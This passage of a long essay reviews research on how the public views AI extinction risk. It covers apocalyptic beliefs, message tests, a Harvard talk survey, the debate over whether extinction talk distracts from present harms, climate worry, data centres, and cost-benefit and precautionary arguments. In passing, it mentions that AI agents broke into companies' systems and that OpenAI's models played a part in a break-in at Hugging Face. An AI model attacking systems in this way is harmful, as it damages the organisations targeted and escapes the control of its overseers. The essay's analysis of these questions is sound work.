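Yudkowsky warns against using this research to dismiss opponents, as when a sceptic attributes fear of AI to science fiction or a worried person attributes calm to wishful thinking. He points out that someone might call a novel about an asteroid strike hysterical, but only astronomy and the historical record can show how often asteroids hit the Earth.

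Suppose a man watches a film about an explosion and becomes convinced that his house has a gas leak. The film explains his belief but has no bearing on whether there is a leak. His neighbours have less reason to rely on his opinion, because he would have been just as worried if the pipes were sound, but they should still check the pipes.

Similarly, evidence that people fear AI because of films, or that researchers are calm because they like their work, would make those attitudes a poor guide to the danger. It would not change the danger itself, and the arguments about AI would still need to be answered.

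### Expecting the end of the world

Some people's pessimism about AI may come from a broader belief that the world is about to end. *End of world beliefs are common*, by Matthew Billet and colleagues, reports six pilot studies and a main survey of 1,409 Americans. Nearly a third of the main sample thought the world would end within their lifetime, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*.

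Billet told DW that some people who expect the world to end mean human extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation into something better, so the one-third figure does not measure how many expect extinction. Religious expectations account for part of the belief. Torres (2017) cites a 2010 Pew poll in which 41% of Americans thought Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. Billet's team also sought out participants from several religious groups, so its one-third may not match the share nationally.

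The researchers measured five aspects of people's beliefs about the end of the world: how near it is, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine or supernatural force will cause it, how much control the person has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. They then randomly assigned each participant to one of five kinds of global risk (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*). One kind was technological risk, which included unregulated AI, and the others included nuclear war, pandemics and natural disasters. Participants rated how severe the risk was and said whether they would support extreme action against it, such as martial law. IFLScience's *Nearly a third of Americans believe that the world will end* gives spending 10% of the country's GDP as another example.

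People who thought the end was near saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action. Those who thought humans would cause the end also saw greater risk, but those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support extreme action. Evangelical Protestants and Muslims scored high on belief in a divine cause, and religious participants generally thought the end was nearer than nonreligious ones did. Religion could therefore make believers more alarmed about AI but less inclined to think that governments should try to stop it.

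People who thought the end of the world would be good tolerated more risk, as one might expect, but they also gave more support to extreme action against it, which puzzled the researchers.

These patterns held after the team controlled for neuroticism, political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and belief in conspiracy theories. But they don't show that apocalyptic beliefs cause fear of AI, since people who already fear AI or climate change may conclude from that fear that humans will soon bring about the end of the world. The study fits YouGov's finding that some people worry about almost any danger a pollster names.

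### Which messages people choose

Campaigners want to know which arguments would move people to act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the Seismic Foundation and its partners tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, a respondent saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

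Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall. They ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the low score is unlikely to be due to chance. But forced choices show only which messages people prefer. A respondent could find a warning about extinction persuasive and still pick one about jobs every time. The test also didn't record whether anyone later signed a petition or contacted a politician. Three messages are also a small sample of a whole theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average, which would otherwise have been about zero.

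The organisations behind the test are not neutral, since they want to mobilise the public in favour of regulating AI. They also accept that AI poses an existential risk, so they had no obvious reason to want that message to fail. They have more of a stake in the strategy they recommend, campaigning on everyday harms, which the test supports.

Their explanation for the low score is less convincing. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The message test did not examine any of these causes. Avoidance of death can't fully explain the score, because messages about weapons of mass destruction scored higher, and the researchers attribute much of the interest in the children's theme to news of young people's suicides. The lack of a personal connection fits the results better.

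### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers an event of about an hour, which gave people more time to reconsider than a short message does. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. He then discussed the subject for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of the university's physics department, who raised counterarguments, before taking questions from the audience. Attendees answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event, and the researchers could match both sets of answers for 89 of roughly 180 people.

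The average estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look larger than it was. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised it. Few participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament changed their minds either, and many of them already knew the arguments. People who have not formed a view are probably easier to persuade, but the Harvard groups are too small to confirm this.

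The study also had no control group, so it can't show that the arguments caused the change. Attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. Forty people answered only the first survey, and unconvinced people may have been less likely to answer the second. Soares and Kestin ran the study, and Soares had an obvious interest in finding that his own talk worked. The audience chose to attend, so the talk might have no effect on people who would never have gone.

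A better test would randomly assign people to hear the case for worry, the case against it or a talk on something else, then ask them again several weeks later. In *The End of the World*, the research institute ORI calls the scientific literature on public views of extinction "scanty". ORI's project, which runs until April 2028, includes nationally representative surveys and experiments with messages about risk.

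Such experiments should also ask people to rank AI against other issues. The share of the Harvard audience who agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, but audience members didn't have to say what should receive less attention in return.

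## How worry about AI relates to climate change and inequality

Critics of the extinction warnings think the warnings already draw attention away from other problems. Some are concerned about harm from today's AI systems, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. Others are concerned about separate dangers, above all climate change. The warnings could reduce attention to one of these sets of problems but not the other, so each claim needs its own evidence.

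### What the critics say

In June 2023, weeks after company heads signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, the *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to build and control AI, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the companies. It also said that doomsday talk lets "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the debate and leaves out other communities.

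*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects other versions of the argument that warnings about existential risk distract from present problems. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, sees the warnings as a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch would rather concentrate on known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* adds environmental harm, estimating that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling.

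*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) compared AI with other dangers and objected that the extinction statement did not mention climate change. It argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It also argued that industry leaders who signed the statement should shut down their data centres at once if they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone.

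Many of these critics suspect that talk of extinction serves the AI industry's interests. But Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also complained about speculative, futuristic predictions and wanted people to focus on current problems. Since both Gebru and Clegg have argued for this focus, asking whom the argument benefits won't settle whether it is true.

### Testing each step of the argument

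Swoboda and colleagues restated the complaint about present harms as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, helps executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write bills about AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms. The researchers asked whether each effect occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

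Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think the release of ChatGPT explains both the money and the fear, and point out that more investment could also pay for work on present harms. AI executives are prominent in the debate, but tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates in their fields, usually by playing down the dangers of their products. Wealth and existing power therefore explain AI executives' influence more simply than talk of extinction does.

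On the third effect, Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company's head called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. Politicians also continued to address present problems. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

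They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, but concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about current systems might spend money on removing bias from training data, which could do little to control a superintelligence.

Their analysis gives stronger grounds for calling the critics' claim unproven than for calling it false. They cite evidence that searches for AI ethics grew or held steady and that funding for organisations in the field continued, but both might have grown faster without the extinction debate. Some of their examples are also out of date, since Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and states had passed at least three laws on advanced AI by September 2026. One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and has an interest in the conclusion.

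*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replies to the Nature editorial by asking why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks. People can care about both, but a regulator with ten inspectors still has to decide how to divide their time between them.

### Five headlines and 10,800 readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

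One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the final experiment, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows the main effects of reading the extinction headlines.

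| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28 | not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. In February, they also slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, whereas the distraction claim implies that those ratings would fall.

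The 0.42-point fall in May is the best evidence for the critics. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They needed the correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck if no effect existed.

In the larger June experiment, the same rating rose slightly. The published result implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a fall as large as the one in May is unlikely among Americans like those in the sample. But half of the May participants were British, and Hoes and Gilardi did not repeat the test in Britain.

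Participants in June thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is surprising if existential harm means the end of humanity. A scale that stops at ten may be too narrow to show the difference, or participants may not have taken the worst outcomes literally.

### From readers to budgets and laws

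One brief exposure to headlines can't show the effect of years of news coverage. People may quickly forget five headlines, but they may come to see a subject as more important if it dominates the news every week. Hoes cautiously concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

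The rating scales also let participants give both bias and extinction the highest score, but a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on both. An experiment could test the critics' concern more directly by asking people to divide a fixed sum between the two after reading the headlines.

Even that would test only individual opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. Officials could neglect those harms even if voters still worried about them. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to follow the same agencies and funders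 for years and compare what they spent on each problem with what they would probably have spent otherwise.

A committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns about AI exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. There are some signs against such an effect. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, has since said that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks campaigners on present harms and campaigners on catastrophe have often benefited from each other's work, even though they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

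### Is worry limited?

Long before the debate about AI, psychologists proposed that people have a limited capacity for worry, so concern about the environment falls when other worries grow. This is called the finite pool of worry hypothesis. Some research found this pattern after the 2008 recession, when people expressed more doubt that climate change was real or serious.

The Covid-19 pandemic was a much harder test. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, about three months into a strict lockdown. If worry were limited in any simple way, concern about climate change should have fallen sharply.

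Concern about climate change stayed almost the same. Three of the four measures of its perceived seriousness showed no significant change, and the fourth, the perceived threat to participants and their families, fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Participants also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and caused by humans. When asked which was the bigger future threat to the world, 55% said climate change and 33% said Covid-19, although participants were almost evenly split on which was the bigger threat to the UK.

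About a third of the original respondents did not take part in the second survey, and those who did may have had firmer views. Climate protests and wildfires were also in the news between the two surveys and could have offset the effect of the pandemic. But people who had heard of these events did not change their views noticeably more than others, so the events are a weak explanation for the stability of views.

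People talked less about climate change early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Among UK tweets that carried a location, the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) also found that attention to climate change fell as attention to Covid-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not. They suggest that attention may be limited even if worry isn't.

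The results on AI and the critics' complaint could both be right. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments limited time, so coverage of extinction risk could push bias or flooding off the agenda without making any reader less worried about them.

Not every study found that worry stayed stable. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites evidence that worry about climate change decreased during the pandemic and armed conflicts, and calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has become a permanent worry for many people because they have known about it for so long. By that reasoning, other concerns would displace worry about AI more easily than worry about climate change, because most people have thought about AI for only a few years.

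### When one worry feeds another

The opposite idea is that concern about one danger makes people more concerned about others. Someone who decides that a pandemic needs a strong government response may conclude that climate change needs one too. In *Credible Threat*, Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues (2020) call this "crowding in" and test it against "crowding out" with an April 2020 survey of 3,203 Americans.

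Researchers randomly assigned people to answer questions about either the coronavirus or climate change. About 800 participants then chose which of six policies they supported, three for each danger. People were more supportive of policies on the danger they had just been asked about, which fits a limited pool of worry. But those who supported policies on one danger were also more likely than others to support policies on the other, which fits crowding in.

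Both results can be true because the questions affected what people had in mind at that moment, whereas a lasting political outlook could make the same person favour government action on many dangers. The second pattern therefore doesn't prove that worrying about a virus causes people to worry about the climate.

There is little direct evidence on whether the same people fear both AI and climate change. In YouGov's 2023 poll on the causes of extinction, 46% were concerned about AI and 52% about climate change. If the two worries were unrelated, about 24% would have been concerned about both (0.46 × 0.52). The true share could be as high as 46% or as low as one in ten, the proportion concerned about all nine causes in the poll. YouGov could settle this for its sample by publishing how answers to the two questions overlapped.

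Indirect evidence suggests that people who worry about AI also tend to worry about climate change and other large-scale risks. Democrats are more concerned than Republicans about climate change, and by 2026 they were also more concerned about extinction from AI. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also gave high estimates of the risks from nuclear war and pathogens.

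People who worry about one harm from AI tend to worry about others as well. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs psychological studies, asked people about 16 possible problems with AI and found that every pair of concerns was positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.48, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and a single general factor accounted for about half the variation in the answers. However, some of the correlation may come from respondents who give high ratings to almost anything.

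### A fear of comfortable people?

Some critics think the fear of superintelligence reflects the circumstances of the people who hold it more than the danger from machines. In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (New York Times, 2016), Kate Crawford, who studies AI's effects on society, argued that the loudest warnings came from affluent white men. She suggested that they might see a superior machine as the greatest threat because they seldom face the problems that software already causes for others, such as biased predictions of who will commit a crime.

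The science fiction writer Ted Chiang offered a different explanation in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017). He discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that most people would find this absurd, but technologists may find it plausible because technology companies already pursue a single goal regardless of the damage. On this view, executives imagine that a machine would behave as their own businesses do.

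Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres added a historical argument to the critique in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They link the pursuit of human-level AI to a group of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that promises of utopia and warnings of extinction come from the same ideology, and that both help justify an AI race that exploits workers and harms the environment.

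*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related criticism about rich and poor countries. It accepts that people shouldn't entirely dismiss existential risk, but questions why wealthy parties in the global North get to call it the most important risk. It argues that this framing encourages investment in digital industries built on colonial injustice, and cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya as a harm that began before modern chatbots.

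The usual reply is that the origin of a fear, whether wealth or a film, doesn't show whether the fear is justified. Chiang's comparison also supports the worried side to some extent. Companies are artificial organisations created for a purpose, and governments often struggle to restrain them. This is one reason to think a more capable artificial agent could also be hard to restrain. Chiang can fairly respond that people designed the incentives companies follow and could give machines better ones, but the dispute is about whether engineers can do so reliably.

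The history that Gebru and Torres describe also doesn't fit everyone who signed the warnings. Bill McKibben has campaigned on climate change for decades, and Steve Bannon and Susan Rice have little ideology in common. Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems with well-defined purposes that people can test for safety. In practice, this requirement would rule out much of what people who fear superintelligence want to ban.

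### Who worries, by income and education

Fear of extinction from AI extends beyond comfortable technologists. A third of Americans saw a high risk of extinction in the ABC poll of October 2026, and people who had worked in the technology industry were about as concerned about extinction from technology as everyone else.

Fewer surveys break down results by income. The GovAI survey published in 2019 found that 59% of Americans with household incomes above $100,000 supported developing AI, compared with 33% of those with incomes below $30,000. Support was 57% among college graduates and 29% among people with no more than a high school education.

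These figures are old, and they measure support for AI rather than fear of extinction. Poorer people may oppose AI because they expect it to take their jobs, and rich people may support its development while fearing its consequences. A current poll would need to report fear of extinction by income and education, along with what respondents think would cause extinction.

However, polls of the public can't settle the critics' complaint about influence. A home care worker and the head of an AI company may be equally afraid of extinction, but a president is more likely to invite the company head to discuss it. The Nature editorial objected to this imbalance, which would exist even if people at every income level were equally afraid.

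### Power stations, water and data centres

Data centres are the most visible link between worry about AI and worry about the environment. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 3,424 adults, conducted between 7 and 24 July by the AP-NORC polling centre (run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago) and the university's energy policy institute. In the survey, 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% in 2025. The share who thought AI would hurt the environment more than help it rose from 33% to 47%.

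Concern rose most among adults under 30, from 38% to 60%, making them the most concerned age group. A year earlier, they had been about as concerned as the others. The break-in at Hugging Face is unlikely to explain much of the rise, because OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the attack only in the last days of the survey.

In 2025, AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* found that 41% of respondents were highly concerned about AI's environmental impact, compared with 29% for meat production and 23% for air travel. These answers don't measure actual damage. Meat production has very large and well-documented emissions, but it is familiar, and few people have recently seen a new kind of cattle farm open near their homes. The Oxford Internet Institute notes that computing produces more emissions than aviation, though computing includes much more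 than AI.

People oppose data centres most strongly when they would be built nearby. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Gallup Poll finds strong opposition to local data centers*, 71% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, compared with 53% who opposed a local nuclear power plant. Opponents most often mentioned electricity and water use, but also noise, traffic, higher bills and the small number of permanent jobs.

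About four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, compared with about two-thirds of Democrats. But Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* reports that about six in ten Americans supported limiting the number of new data centres. According to AP-NORC, most Americans supported such limits regardless of party, along with rules requiring data centres to use clean energy and pay for grid upgrades.

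People worried about household bills and people worried about superintelligence might both vote to limit data centres, since developers need enormous computing power to train advanced models. This alliance could break down if a company built its own solar farm and paid for its grid connection, which might satisfy those worried about bills but wouldn't address fears of superintelligence.

### Jobs, wealth and power

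Inequality caused by AI could count as an existential catastrophe if it became extreme and permanent. Workers have some influence over companies and governments because both depend on their labour and taxes. If AI systems did nearly all the work, owners would need employees less, and governments could collect most of their revenue from a few companies. Most people could then lose their influence even if AI systems stayed under human control.

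People who fear concentrated power expect a small group to control AI, while people who fear uncontrolled machines expect that nobody will. These concerns overlap if a small group rushes to build AI that it can't control, or lets AI make important decisions in order to gain an advantage over rivals.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harm from existing AI can make other existential risks worse, even without superintelligence. For example, software that spreads falsehoods and deepens distrust could make it harder for governments to cooperate during a pandemic or a nuclear crisis. Reducing that harm would help people now and make a later catastrophe less likely.

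Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, similarly argue that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Rules that require companies to test their systems and hold them responsible for the damage they cause could plausibly serve both purposes. Other measures would not, such as retraining people who lose their jobs, which does nothing to control a superintelligence. This overlap weakens the claim that the two causes must compete, but some choices between them remain.

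### AI and climate change as public issues

In 2023, far more people worried about climate change than about AI. GlobeScan's *Putting AI Concerns in Perspective* (2023) reports that 64% of people across 31 countries and territories called climate change a very serious global challenge, while 26% said the same of AI. The poll took place before AI agents broke into companies' systems, so the gap may have narrowed since.

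Climate change gives people much more visible damage to worry about than AI does. In the July 2026 AP-NORC poll, 94% of Americans said they had experienced extreme weather in their community in the past year. A third said their home insurance premiums or deductibles had risen because of it, and a quarter had considered moving. AI also causes damage, but nobody has experienced a smaller version of human extinction the way people experience a hotter summer.

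Experts also agree much more about climate change than about AI risk. *Consensus on Consensus* (2016), by John Cook and colleagues, reports that 90% to 100% of publishing climate scientists, depending on the study, agree that humans are causing global warming. AI researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction or disempowerment range from zero to well over half. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the climate scientists agreed on the cause of warming, not on whether it will end humanity. The closest equivalent for AI would be a statement that it already causes some harm, which few researchers would dispute.

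Democrats and Republicans still disagree about climate change, despite agreement among scientists and visible damage. In the same AP-NORC poll, 92% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans believed climate change was happening, and 68% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans thought human activity was the main cause. Both gaps are about twice the 16-point gap between the parties on whether AI poses a high risk of extinction.

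American politicians and voters became more divided on climate change over several decades, even as the evidence for it grew stronger, which casts some doubt on the hope that a serious AI accident would unite the public. After an AI disaster, one party might blame the technology and the other a foreign enemy or a careless company. Partisanship needn't prevent all action, though. In the AP-NORC poll, eight in ten Americans, including large majorities of both parties, supported protecting conservation land and wildlife. Similarly, 91% told Quinnipiac that guardrails for AI were important, though they disagreed about the danger.

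Pessimism about climate change is widespread among young people. Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries for *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government responses to climate change* (2021). Of those surveyed, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 56% said it made them think humanity is doomed. More than 45% said their feelings about climate change negatively affected their daily lives.

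"Doomed" is vague, and some who agreed with it may have meant decades of hardship rather than extinction. The question was also yes or no, which is easier to agree with than a numerical probability. Even so, many of these young people had a bleak view of the future before ChatGPT existed. YouGov's 2023 finding that 60% of American adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity may partly reflect the same pessimism. Asking the same young people whether AI and climate change each make them think humanity is doomed would show how much of their fear is specific to AI.

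## The case for precaution and the objections to it

People who agree that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% can still disagree about whether to spend money on preventing it, because the decision also depends on what a catastrophe would destroy, how much the available work would reduce the risk, and what that work would cost. The main arguments for acting on a disputed danger differ in whose lives they include and whether they depend on a probability estimate.

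### What humanity would lose

Parfit judged extinction far worse than near-extinction because of how long the future could be. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth will probably stay habitable for at least another billion years.

Nick Bostrom quantified this in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ more human lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Settling other planets would make both numbers far larger.

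Bostrom assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when the person lives or whether they exist yet. Many people reject the last assumption. They may think that killing someone is terrible but that no one loses anything if a person is never born.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, add the objection that the argument would require a government to accept enormous costs for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would soon remove a government that, for example, raised taxes and cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies.

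### Counting only people now alive

Shulman and Thornley therefore leave out future generations and use a method that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk, rather than what they would pay to avoid certain death.

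Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year American programme that includes prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Even with a low value of $7 million per life and a steep discount for benefits ten years away, its benefits are worth $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans alive today.

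The result depends on averaging over possible outcomes, as a simpler example shows. Suppose a programme cuts the risk that all 330 million Americans die in the next decade by 0.1 percentage points. It saves 330,000 expected lives (330 million × 0.001), worth $3.3 trillion at $10 million each. The programme would almost certainly save either nobody or everybody, and the 330,000 is an average over those possibilities.

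A sceptic might start from the superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, or roughly 0.05% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. The table compares this view with others.

| View | Risk over the decade | Share of the risk removed | Reduction, percentage points | Expected lives saved | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 1% | A tenth | 0.1 | 330,000 | $3.3 trillion |
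| Sceptical | 0.05% | A tenth | 0.005 | 16,500 | $165 billion |
| Sceptical, but hopeful about the work | 0.05% | Half | 0.025 | 82,500 | $825 billion |
| Very worried, but doubtful about the work | 10% | One ten-thousandth | 0.001 | 3,300 | $33 billion |

At a cost of $400 billion, the hopeful sceptic should fund the programme and the very worried person should not. The programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.012 percentage points, whatever the starting risk. The starting risk matters only because it limits how large the reduction can be. Cost-benefit analysis has no fixed threshold like the 30% that Coleman and colleagues' participants typically required.

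The weakest part of Shulman and Thornley's case is therefore their estimate that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. To defend it, they ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and suggest that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This explains what the estimate means but gives little evidence that it is right.

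### How much safety money can buy

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI alone. He points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per capita.

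Jones then has to assume how well the spending works. In his baseline case, AI poses a 1% risk over ten years, at most half of that risk is avoidable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. In his March 2025 draft, the best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

The assumptions do not seem to support such a high figure. Spending a full year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, is assumed to reduce the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 per person at $10 million per life. The first dollars spent would do more good than later ones, but not nearly enough to close the gap. The draft appears to compare the benefit with a single year's lost consumption, although the spending lasts for ten years. Jones still concludes in the abstract of the published chapter that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year.

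Even in the draft's model, the best policy was to spend nothing in 33% of 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, because the risk was low or work to reduce it was ineffective. Spending nothing would also be best if the risk in the baseline case were 0.1% instead of 1%.

Jones is also far less optimistic than Shulman and Thornley about what the work would achieve. In his baseline case, $400 billion would reduce the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what they expect from their programme. Their programme also covers nuclear war and pandemics, which may explain some of the difference, but neither estimate comes from measured results. Someone deciding whether to fund AI safety would probably learn more from evidence about what the research achieves than from another survey of P(doom).

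### Acting without a probability

Some people argue that governments should act before anyone can estimate the probability of a disaster. The precautionary principle is usually summarized as "better safe than sorry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators often ignored such possible dangers because nobody had proved a causal link, and the proof often came too late to prevent severe harm.

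In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) defends a version of the precautionary principle that applies only to catastrophes. He argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. He also distinguishes risk, where people can estimate probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* suggests that some problems raised by AI may involve uncertainty in this sense.

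When probabilities are unavailable, one possible rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* discusses it in connection with global warming, where the worst cases could be catastrophic and scientists could not say how likely they were.

In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein objects that every option carries risks, including doing nothing, so anyone who tries to take precautions against every risk will find every option forbidden. The worst outcome of building superintelligence is that it kills everyone, but the worst outcome of not building it might be that an engineered virus kills everyone when a superintelligence could have stopped it. Maximin gives no basis for choosing between two options that could both end in extinction. Bostrom points out that if people can never rule out extinction, following maximin would mean choosing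 whatever they would enjoy most if extinction were certain.

Precautionary rules are more useful when only one option carries a risk of catastrophe. For example, Shulman and Thornley mention a proposal to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons. A country that did this might lose a little speed, but it would be hard to argue that the decision could cause human extinction. A worldwide ban on advanced AI is much harder to justify by precaution alone, because it would give up the protection that AI might provide against other dangers.

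### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Suppose an unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to use magic to create a trillion happy lives in return. The man is almost certain this is a lie, but if he decides by multiplying probabilities by lives, the stranger can keep raising the offer until the calculation favors handing over the wallet. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. They use the term "fanaticism" for a willingness to let tiny chances of enormous gains decide everything.

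The objection is serious for the argument based on the size of the future. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a trillion saves 10,000 lives in expectation, worth $100 billion at $10 million per life. Bostrom accepts that even the tiniest reduction might be worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. If only the 330 million Americans now alive count, the same reduction is worth $3,300, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis largely avoids the problem.

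*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that people who care about the distant future do not have to rely on tiny probabilities. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to call humanity's survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely.

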